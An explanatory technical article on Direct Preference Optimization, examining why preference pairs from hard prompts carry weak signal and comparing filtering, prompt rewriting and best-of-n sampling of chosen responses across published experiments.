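# Can better chosen responses make up for weak preference signal on hard prompts in DPO?

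## How DPO learns from a pair of answers, and how a pair can carry little signal

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt, a better answer (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response), and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that get high scores from that model. DPO skips the reinforcement learning. It usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate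 good answers with no bad ones for contrast.

A model learns very little from some preference pairs, and prompts that it answers badly seem to produce a disproportionate number of them. One remedy is to use a better chosen answer, obtained by sampling more answers, asking a stronger model or editing the existing one. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tried this on only the hardest prompts and saw no gain. Yet other experiments have found that improving the chosen answers across a whole dataset helps a great deal. Understanding how both results could be true requires knowing how DPO learns from a pair.

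### From a prompt to a training pair

In the original design, developers sampled two answers from the SFT model and people picked the better one. Much of the later work hands the picking to a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. The recipe of Xiao, Kim and colleagues is typical:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the model that is about to be trained.
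2. Score all five with a public reward model (theirs is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2).
3. Keep the answer with the highest reward as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. The other three go to waste.
4. Train the model with DPO on the resulting pairs.

On-policy answers come from the model being trained. Off-policy answers come from anywhere else, such as a stronger model or a human writer, and may be ones the model being trained would almost never write. Most experiments sample only once, before training begins, so even their "on-policy" answers come from the model as it was at the start. Some developers mix the two kinds. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) paired answers from its own SFT model with answers from other models for part of its preference data.

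### The dataset, the model and the benchmark

Several experiments on this question take their prompts mostly from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 63,967 instructions collected from six public sources. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The published answers are therefore off-policy for nearly any model one might train, and many later experiments keep only the prompts and sample fresh answers.

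A common starting point for DPO is the Tulu 3 8B SFT model. Lambert and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 939,344 prompts, and they released the checkpoint from every stage of their training. The SFT checkpoint has had no preference training, which makes the effect of DPO easy to see. Their DPO run with a length-normalised loss and about 271,000 pairs raised the model's score from 12.4 to 33.5 on the benchmark described next.

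That benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, gives 805 instructions to the model being tested and to a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

Answer length strongly distorts the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set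 the length term to zero and compute the win rate from the other two. This length-controlled win rate (LC) varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same manipulation. It also tracks Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, more closely than the raw win rate does (a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.94). LC corrects only for length, so any preference the judge has for lists or a confident tone still affects the score.

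A one-point difference in LC win rate between two trained models is weak evidence that one is better, because with 805 instructions, sampling error alone can put a standard error of about 1.6 points on a raw win rate near 30%. LC scores from different papers are also not directly comparable. Xiao, Kim and colleagues measured 18.10 for an SFT checkpoint whose developers reported 12.4, presumably because the evaluation settings differed. The models are small and the benchmark is old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores can show which training method did better from a given starting model, but they don't measure how good the best current systems are.

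### The loss and its gradient

DPO rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

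The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The probability here depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both rewards leaves it unchanged, so two excellent answers and two dreadful ones give the same probability if their rewards differ by the same amount.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to write the reward in terms of the language model itself. Training with DPO treats the following quantity as the reward of an answer:

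$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model from which training starts. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near that reference. An answer thus has a high implicit reward if the model has become more likely to write it than the reference was. (The full derivation has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels as soon as one subtracts two rewards.) Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, and asking for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss:

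$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, shows what a pair does to the model:

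$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the second factor makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model currently ranks the two answers the wrong way round. The weight is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2 and 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2.

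At the first training step, the model and the reference are the same network, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero. Every pair in the dataset therefore has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, however far apart the reward model scored the two answers. DPO uses those scores only to decide which answer is preferred and which is rejected. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, lists this as a known limitation of the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proposes subtracting from the margin an amount that grows with the difference in scores. With an offset of 2, a pair would start with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

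Pairs can also keep nearly equal weights well beyond the first step. Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained the Tulu model with $\beta = 0.01$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 20 relative to the rejected one, which is a modest shift over several hundred words. The margin is then only $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45.

Pairs with equal weights can still have different effects, because the second factor depends on the two texts. If the texts are nearly the same, the push up and the push down mostly cancel. If they differ a lot, the update can be large, even if the difference has nothing to do with quality.

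### Three ways for a pair to be weak

A pair can carry little preference signal because the two answers are about equally good, because the label is unreliable, or because the answers differ mainly in ways that don't affect their quality. These problems often occur together, but they need different fixes.

Weak signal is easiest to quantify when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Here the reward gap is the true difference in quality on the Bradley-Terry scale, and one annotator labels each pair. The annotator picks the better answer about 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and about 88% of the time when it is 2. A wrong label pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from a right one, so the average push toward the better answer depends on the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones.

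| Reward gap | Label is right | Right minus wrong | DPO weight at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.5 |

Out of a hundred pairs with a gap of 0.2, some 45 push the wrong way and cancel 45 of the 55 that push the right way. All hundred cost the same to train on. The average push towards the better answer is more than seven times as strong at a gap of 2, and DPO's weighting does nothing at the start to favour those pairs. (When a reward model does the labelling there is no coin-flip, since it gives the same verdict every time. The 55% is then the chance that a person would agree with it, provided its scores are well calibrated. UltraFeedback's 1-to-5 ratings are on a different scale, and these percentages do not carry over to them.)

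Experiments have found that DPO gives worse results when the two answers in a pair have similar scores. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt, picked out answers at seven points from the lowest reward to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. When the chosen answer's reward was two standard deviations above the prompt's mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an LC of 34.63 with a rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean, and 48.18 with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback's own pairs into three groups by score gap, trained on 5,000 from each, and found that results fell as the gap shrank. About half of all pairs in the dataset differ by less than one point.

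Pang and colleagues also note that training on such pairs can lower the probability of both answers, including the chosen one, a side effect researchers call likelihood displacement. They tentatively suggest that small differences between two nearly identical texts make the gradients unstable. The same pairs were useful when they trained the model to imitate only the chosen answers. So the chosen answer in a pair with a small gap may still be good, and the rejected answer may be just as good.

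The judge can also mislabel a pair when one answer is much better than the other. For example, it may score a fluent proof with a fatal error above a clumsy correct one. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments on 400 pairs with those of three human annotators, allowing ties, so guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another slightly less often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement is real difference of opinion that a better judge would not remove. Picking the highest- and lowest-scored answers makes labels somewhat less reliable, because the highest of five noisy scores is likely to be inflated by error.

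DPO does not correct for wrong labels. A reversed label flips the sign of the update, and if the model comes to favour the answer labelled as worse, the margin becomes negative and the pair gets *more* weight. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to fix this during training by sorting pairs into clean pairs, flipped pairs and ties, where a tie is two good answers, two bad answers, or a pair whose direction is unclear from the model's margin. Reversing the update helps with a flipped pair but not with a tie, because a tie has no right direction to restore.

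Irrelevant differences between the answers are the hardest fault to spot, because they can be present even when the label is right and the gap is wide. If the better answer in most pairs is also the longer one, or the one with headings, the model can lower its loss by learning to write long answers with headings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared an extreme case, in which all the pairs come from the same two models, with pairs from a pool of models ranked by a judge. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the model in training ranks correctly, differed by about 27% between the two set-ups. The paper interprets this as a sign that the two-model data contained systematic cues other than quality, which the model used to improve its training figures without giving better answers. To guard against this, Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes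 from the same family in their pool, so that one style of writing appears in both good and bad answers.

Some recent work measures these faults in each pair. *SP^2DPO* (2026) has a language model rate how much useful behaviour separates the two answers, state how certain that rating is, and assign the difference to one of six categories, including "Style". The instructions tell the model not to rate cosmetic differences highly.

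### Why suspicion falls on hard prompts

Xiao, Kim and colleagues call a prompt hard when the model's sampled answers have a low mean reward. Such prompts might suffer from all three faults. If the model cannot do the task, its five attempts may all fail, and the "chosen" response is then just the least bad of them. A reward model has to rank five failures, which is probably harder than telling a success from a failure. And if none of the five gets the substance right, the top one may outrank the bottom one because of its length or confident tone.

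A prompt with a low mean reward can still have a wide spread of rewards. If the model solves a problem once in five tries, the mean is low, but the tries provide an excellent pair, with one right answer and one wrong one. Hard prompts may usually give a weak preference signal, but this doesn't follow from the definition of a hard prompt and needs evidence.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues reasoned that a weak model may be unable to find a good answer within five samples, so they raised the number of samples to 20 for hard prompts and, separately, took chosen answers from a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Extra sampling helps least on prompts where the model's answers have similar rewards. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five samples differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. Taking the chosen answer from 20 samples, while keeping the worst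 of five as the rejected answer, widens the gap to about 3.0. If the standard deviation is one reward unit, this is a useful increase, though the gap was already wide. If it is a tenth of a unit, the gap grows only from 0.23 to 0.30, and the chance of a correct label rises from about 56% to 57%.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, taking the chosen answer from a stronger model can make the gap much wider and the preference label more reliable. But the rejected answer still comes from the weaker model, so the two can also differ in irrelevant ways, such as each model's usual length, layout and phrasing.

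The DPO loss also limits how much a better chosen answer can help, because replacing a mediocre answer with an excellent one leaves the pair's starting weight at 0.5. Any benefit has to come from making the new answer's words more likely and from the label being right more often.

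## What hard prompts cost, and what dropping or rewriting them gains

Before trying to repair hard prompts, it is worth knowing how much harm they do. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, the first version of the paper they later renamed *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They took about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled ten answers to each from the model they were about to train, scored the answers with the Skywork reward model and averaged the scores:

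$$D(P_i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward of the $j$-th answer to prompt $P_i$. In most of the experiments, the hard prompts are the quarter with the lowest scores.

The score seems to measure something real. GPT-4o's difficulty labels agreed with it more than 85% of the time. The rankings for Tulu and for a Llama model had a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). More than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quartile were the same for both models, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Tulu is a fine-tuned Llama, though, so unrelated models might agree less. Replacing Skywork with another reward model, ArmoRM, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.72 with the original and shared about 9,400 of its hardest prompts.

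Their argument that ten samples are enough is weaker. They compared the distribution of scores from ten samples with the one from twenty, and cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value below 0.05 as support. But a small p-value in that test is evidence that the distributions *differ*. The mistake probably does no harm, because with 61,000 prompts even a trivial difference would produce a small p-value.

### The loss from training on hard prompts

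The main experiment used two small models, Tulu and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained each model once on the hardest quarter of the prompts and three times on random samples of the same size from the rest.

| Training prompts | Tulu LC | Tulu raw win rate | Tulu answer length | Mistral LC | Mistral raw win rate | Mistral answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.10 | 10.90 | 1,115 | 17.63 | 14.68 | 1,594 |
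| Hardest quartile | 24.23 | 18.78 | 1,502 | 25.96 | 23.11 | 1,718 |
| Easier prompts (mean of three runs) | 29.53 | 32.09 | 2,112 | 28.62 | 28.31 | 2,031 |

Hard prompts improved both models, but less than easier prompts did. Tulu gained 6.1 points of LC from hard prompts, a little over half of the 11.4 it gained from easier ones. Mistral's gain from hard prompts was about three quarters of its gain from easier ones. Across three runs per model on easier prompts, LC ranged from 28.15 to 30.83 for Tulu and from 28.32 to 28.81 for Mistral. For both models, the difference between hard and easier prompts is larger than this variation, although each had only one run on hard prompts.

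Training on easier prompts nearly doubled the length of Tulu's answers, while training on hard prompts added about a third. Length explains much of the raw 13-point difference between the two, which shrinks to about 5 points under length control. Perhaps the best of five answers to an easy prompt tends to be the long one, and this is less true of hard prompts. Easy pairs would then teach a model to write longer answers.

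In the later version, Xiao, Kim and colleagues also compared the quartiles and found a clear upward trend in performance from harder prompts to easier ones. Whatever makes hard prompts less useful therefore seems to vary by degree. If the only problem were broken prompts in the hardest quartile, performance should be lower there and roughly flat across the other three.

### What a low mean reward measures

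The difficulty score assumes that rewards for different prompts are on a common scale. Training a reward model only on comparisons doesn't directly encourage this, because only reward differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model. The reward levels probably do carry some information, given the agreement with ArmoRM, which learned largely from absolute ratings, but they may not measure difficulty in the ordinary sense.

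The prompt may instead be badly written. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct grade the quality of prompts in five preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. In most of the datasets, chosen answers to better-written prompts had higher average rewards.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, studied 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of messages that real people sent to a chatbot. GPT-4 judged 31.6% of the prompts to be low quality and refused to answer 12.3% on safety grounds. When Yu and colleagues kept only prompts whose rejected answer had a fairly high reward, those shares fell to 7.9% and 0.04%. A low reward for the rejected answer was thus often a sign of a low-quality prompt or a request that a model would refuse.

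UltraFeedback is cleaner, and Djuhera and colleagues' judge rated more than three quarters of its prompts good or excellent. But some of its prompts are odd. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, quote one that asks "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" Their model answered 2 cm one time and 2.5 cm another. A model can learn nothing from a preference between these two answers, and more sampling would not settle which is right.

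The claim that hard prompts carry a weak preference signal is an inference from how the trained models performed. This evidence does not establish that hard prompts produce pairs with small reward gaps. Xiao, Kim and colleagues plotted how mean rewards vary across prompts, but they did not report how much rewards vary within a prompt or how large the gaps were in their training pairs.

Other researchers' measurements disagree on whether poorly written prompts have larger or smaller reward gaps between answers. Lee and colleagues graded how well written 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions were and sampled 16 answers to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The best and worst answers had average rewards of 0.150 and 0.092 for good instructions, and 0.128 and 0.063 for poor ones. Poor instructions had lower rewards but a slightly wider gap, 0.065 against 0.058. This fits a hypothesis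 of Yu and colleagues that answers to a vague prompt differ more because it can be interpreted in several ways. Djuhera and colleagues report larger gaps for better-written prompts, but they looked at ready-made pairs rather than the best and worst of many samples. All of these comparisons sort prompts by how well they are written, which overlaps with mean reward but is not the same property.

Researchers use "difficult" to mean different things, which complicates the question. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call a pair difficult when its reward gap is small. They assumed a perfect reward model to rule out label errors, and found that easier pairs consistently trained better models. Training on the easiest 20% often worked as well as training on the whole dataset, or better, and easier pairs kept their advantage when they added noise to the rewards.

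In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) got better results by selecting pairs with *small* gaps in DPO's implicit rewards. This result is not evidence that hard prompts are useful in the sense that Xiao, Kim and colleagues intend. A small implicit gap may only mean that the model has not yet learned a distinction that is clear to a judge. Such a pair could have a large gap under an ordinary reward model, and its prompt could have any mean reward.

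### Dropping the hard prompts

Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that removing the hardest quartile of prompts slightly improved performance on both models. If hard prompts merely taught a model less than other prompts do, removing them would have saved computing time but slightly reduced performance. The researchers then tried other cut-offs.

| Training prompts | Tulu LC | Mistral LC |
|---|---|---|
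| All | 34.37 | 29.24 |
| 2025 version: without the hardest 30% (Tulu) or 50% (Mistral) | 36.87 | 30.99 |
| 2026 version: only the easiest 30% | 38.89 | 31.43 |

Training on less data does not explain the gain, because random subsets of the same size did worse. Tulu scored about 33.5 with a random subset in either version.

The two versions differ on what share of prompts to remove. In the 2025 version, Xiao, Kim and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 50% of the prompts for Tulu. The score peaked at 30%, and they attributed the decline after that to the loss of valuable training signal. In the 2026 version, the score peaks at 70%, outside the earlier range. The score for the full set is identical in both versions, so the training settings had presumably not changed. It would be strange for the score to rise until 30%, fall, and then climb to a higher peak at 70%, so noise probably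 affected at least one of the two results.

They also suggest tuning the cut-off on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2, where they report the gain. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If five cut-offs were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the three Tulu runs on easier prompts, the best of the five would beat their average by about 1.5 points. That could be more than half of the 2.5-point gain in the 2025 version, but it is too little to explain the 4.5-point gain in the 2026 version.

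Some of their evidence is less exposed to this problem. In the 2025 version, they kept the 30% cut-off for Tulu and changed the reward model. LC rose from 36.39 to 39.01 with ArmoRM and from 37.59 to 39.89 with a third reward model. They also tested the models trained without the hard prompts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user queries, many about programming. Scores there rose only slightly, from 39.2 to 39.8 for Tulu and from 20.1 to 20.6 for Mistral. But removing prompts at random lowered Tulu's score to 36.2, so the hard prompts were at least far more dispensable than ordinary ones.

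Yu and colleagues reported a much larger gain from filtering. They kept a WildChat prompt only if its rejected answer was above the median in both reward and length and its reward gap was *below* the median. This left 4,538 of 20,000 prompts. Filtering raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's LC after DPO from 48.4 to 57.8, even though Xiao, Kim and colleagues found almost no penalty from UltraFeedback's hard prompts for this model. The same thresholds raised the LC of a 70-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 67.7.

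Yu and colleagues' preference for small gaps may not contradict the evidence that DPO learns better from large ones, because their gaps are between the best and worst of 64 answers. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, twice as far as the best and worst of five. A below-median gap in their data could easily be a wide one in most other experiments. Much of their gain may also come from cleaning up a dataset in which nearly a third of the prompts were poor.

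Filtering by reward also changes what the remaining prompts are about. Djuhera and colleagues built a training mixture from well-written prompts whose chosen answer had a reward above both a set minimum and the rejected answer's reward. A Llama model trained on this mixture scored 54.16 across 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it scored with the best existing dataset, and it did worse on programming and instruction-following. The score rose to 56.04 after they added 17,000 pairs, mostly in maths and code, and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only average in quality.

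Pruning by mean reward might have a similar side effect, which in this case might inflate the measured gains. If UltraFeedback's low-reward prompts are disproportionately maths and code, removing them would make the training set more like AlpacaEval 2, which leans towards general questions and writing. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the gains were so much smaller on Arena-Hard.

### Rewriting weak instructions

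Lee and colleagues proposed in August 2026 to keep these prompts and rewrite them. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample two answers to an instruction from the model about to undergo DPO, and score them with ArmoRM.
2. If the lower reward is under 0.13, ask GPT-4o to grade the instruction from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria, with a short comment. The criteria are clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format.
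3. Give GPT-4o the instruction and the comments, and have it write a better version with the same intent.
4. Sample and score two new answers. Repeat from step 2 if the lower reward is still under 0.13, for up to three rounds.
5. Use the answer with the higher reward as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one.

The needle question was rewritten to ask for the typical length of the needles vets use in monkeys' ears and the purpose of the procedure. The two new answers were more concrete and roughly consistent with each other. Feedback and rewriting cost about a quarter of a US cent per instruction, or about $83 for one pass over the 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions in the main experiment.

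In that experiment, Lee and colleagues compared rewriting with filtering and with improving the answers. They improved the answers with Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises an answer and then revises it. All the scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after DPO. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so these scores are not comparable with the LC scores above.

| Training data | AlpacaEval LC |
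|---|---|
| Original | 11.90 |
| Answers revised with Self-Refine | 11.81 |
| Low-reward examples filtered out | 9.00 |
| Filter of Yu and colleagues | 8.63 |
| Weak instructions rewritten | 18.78 |

Revising the questions raised LC by almost seven points, while revising the answers did not improve it. On its face, this suggests that better answers don't fix bad pairs.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though. In another experiment, which Lee and colleagues describe as having the same settings, a fine-tuned Llama model did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o. The model trained on the original data scored 17.59, 5.7 points higher than in the main comparison, and rewriting raised the score only to 19.00. With Mistral, rewriting raised it from 12.95 to 14.60. When they generated fresh answers and retrained the model over three rounds, rewriting added between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Rewriting helped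 in all these experiments, but a gain of one or two points looks more typical than seven. The finding that Self-Refine and the filters did poorly also depends on the unusually low baseline in the main comparison.

The filtering results conflict with those of Xiao, Kim and colleagues, who also used UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that two answers give a much noisier estimate of a prompt's reward level than ten do. They are even less informative about its reward gap, which Yu and colleagues estimated from 64 answers.

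It is also unclear how many instructions Lee and colleagues rewrote. They describe 0.13 as the cut-off for the top 30% of rewards, but elsewhere they say that this threshold leads to rewriting about 30% of instructions. If 70% of rewards are below the threshold, the lower of two rewards will be below it for between 70% and 91% of instructions, depending on how strongly the two rewards are correlated. The lower reward averaged 0.100 before rewriting, which fits that range better than it fits 30%.

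Selecting only the low-reward instructions for rewriting may not matter. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction once, LC reached 19.54, slightly higher than with the selective procedure. Rewriting every instruction without the seven criteria gave 16.23. Clearer instructions seem to help DPO in general, and the experiment doesn't show a particular benefit from fixing the ones the model answers badly.

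Rewriting a prompt sometimes replaces the task. Human annotators compared 60 instructions with their rewritten versions and judged that 66.7% had the same intent, 21.7% had shifted slightly and 8.3% had shifted a lot. One prompt asked how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, and GPT-4o turned it into an instruction to chop carrots, onions and peppers safely with a knife. A model can learn something from the new prompt, but not how to respond to a person who asks about the corkscrew. Overall, the rewritten instructions scored slightly higher than the originals on a standard measure of how hard an instruction is to follow (0.68 versus 0.64).

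Lee and colleagues argue that rewriting helps because it raised the rewards of both the best and the worst sampled answers. Improving the worst answer, they argue, keeps a pair from becoming too easy, since DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates. This is unconvincing for their own training runs, because they used the same low $\beta$ (0.01) as Xiao, Kim and colleagues, which keeps the weights of different pairs nearly equal well into training. They also argue that improving the best answer gives the model a better target. If so, improving the chosen answer should help without any change to the instruction. When they used Self-Refine to improve answers, the raw win rate rose from 5.91 to 7.32, but LC did not change.

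## Picking the chosen response from more samples on every prompt

The simplest way to find a better chosen answer is to sample more answers and keep the best one. This takes more computing time but doesn't require a stronger model or any editing. Most developers still sample only a few. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent family of Japanese models, describes sampling four answers per prompt and pairing the ones a judge model scored highest and lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that DPO improved with more samples, but only after they changed how they picked the *rejected* answer. Xiao, Kim and colleagues later used this recipe on hard prompts alone, so it matters how much the recipe helps on a whole dataset.

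### More samples with the usual recipe

Xiao, Ye and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and two base models they had already fine-tuned on chat data. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct they also tried 400 samples.

Sampling more responses per prompt did not help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an LC of 45.23 with 5 samples, 46.88 with 20, 42.98 with 60 and 42.01 with 400. The small rise at 20 may be noise. Mistral-Instruct also improved slightly before declining, and neither base model improved consistently.

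Increasing the number of samples changes both halves of the pair, because the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse. The researchers separated the two effects with the 21 pairings described earlier, training all four models on each. The seven points were the lowest answer, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's 200 rewards. These are the LC scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

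| Rejected answer | Chosen: $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| $\mu$ | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | | | 25.94 |

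With the rejected answer held at $\mu-2\sigma$, improving the chosen answer improved the model, but with shrinking returns. Raising the chosen answer from $\mu-\sigma$ to $\mu+2\sigma$ in steps of one standard deviation added 9.2 points, then 6.2, then 3.2. Going from $\mu+2\sigma$ to the best of 200 answers added nothing.

The lowest-reward answer made a poor rejected response. Replacing it with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$, while keeping the highest-reward answer as the chosen response, raised LC by 5.0 points for this model and by 0.7 to 3.7 points for the other three, so a wider reward gap is not always better. Pairs of the highest and lowest answers also gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss the researchers recorded, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest answer may work poorly because the worst of 200 answers is often garbled or off-topic. A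 model can easily learn to avoid such answers, but it gains little because it would rarely have written them anyway.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues conclude that a rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ is crucial, which is too strong for the Llama models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did almost as well with a rejected answer at $\mu-\sigma$ or at the mean, so the rejected answer only needed to avoid the very bottom and stay well below the chosen answer. The choice mattered more for Mistral-Instruct, whose LC fell from 34.23 at $\mu-2\sigma$ to 31.69 at $\mu-\sigma$ and 28.90 at the mean.

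The gap alone does not explain the scores either. Three pairings in the table have a gap of $2\sigma$, yet LC rises from 38.79 to 43.71 to 47.81 as the pair moves up the distribution. LC also rises for the two base models, while Mistral-Instruct does best with the middle pair.

In tests, choosing the answers closest to $\mu\pm3\sigma$ or $\mu\pm4\sigma$ made no real difference compared with using the highest and lowest answers. This was almost bound to happen. If rewards are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of prompts would have any answer above $\mu+4\sigma$ among 200, so the answer closest to that point is nearly always the highest one.

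### The worst of five as the rejected answer

Estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every prompt takes many samples, so the final recipe instead uses the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the chosen one. With $n=5$, this is the usual recipe, and increasing $n$ changes only the chosen response.

With this recipe, performance rose for all four models as $n$ went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Scoring the answers with Skywork instead of ArmoRM gave a similar rise followed by a plateau. The paper also reports no loss on four academic benchmarks, including tests of grade-school maths and science questions.

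| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Best of 400, worst of 5 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |
| Best and worst of 5, as other researchers reported it | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |

Increasing the samples per prompt from 5 to 400 raises LC by 3.9 points over the researchers' own five-sample run, which scored 45.23, but by only 0.9 points over the published score for the same model and recipe. Both gains are small for 80 times as much sampling.

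These results also show that the problem with the usual recipe is its rejected answers. The first two rows of the table use equally good chosen answers, so the seven-point gap between them must come from the rejected ones.

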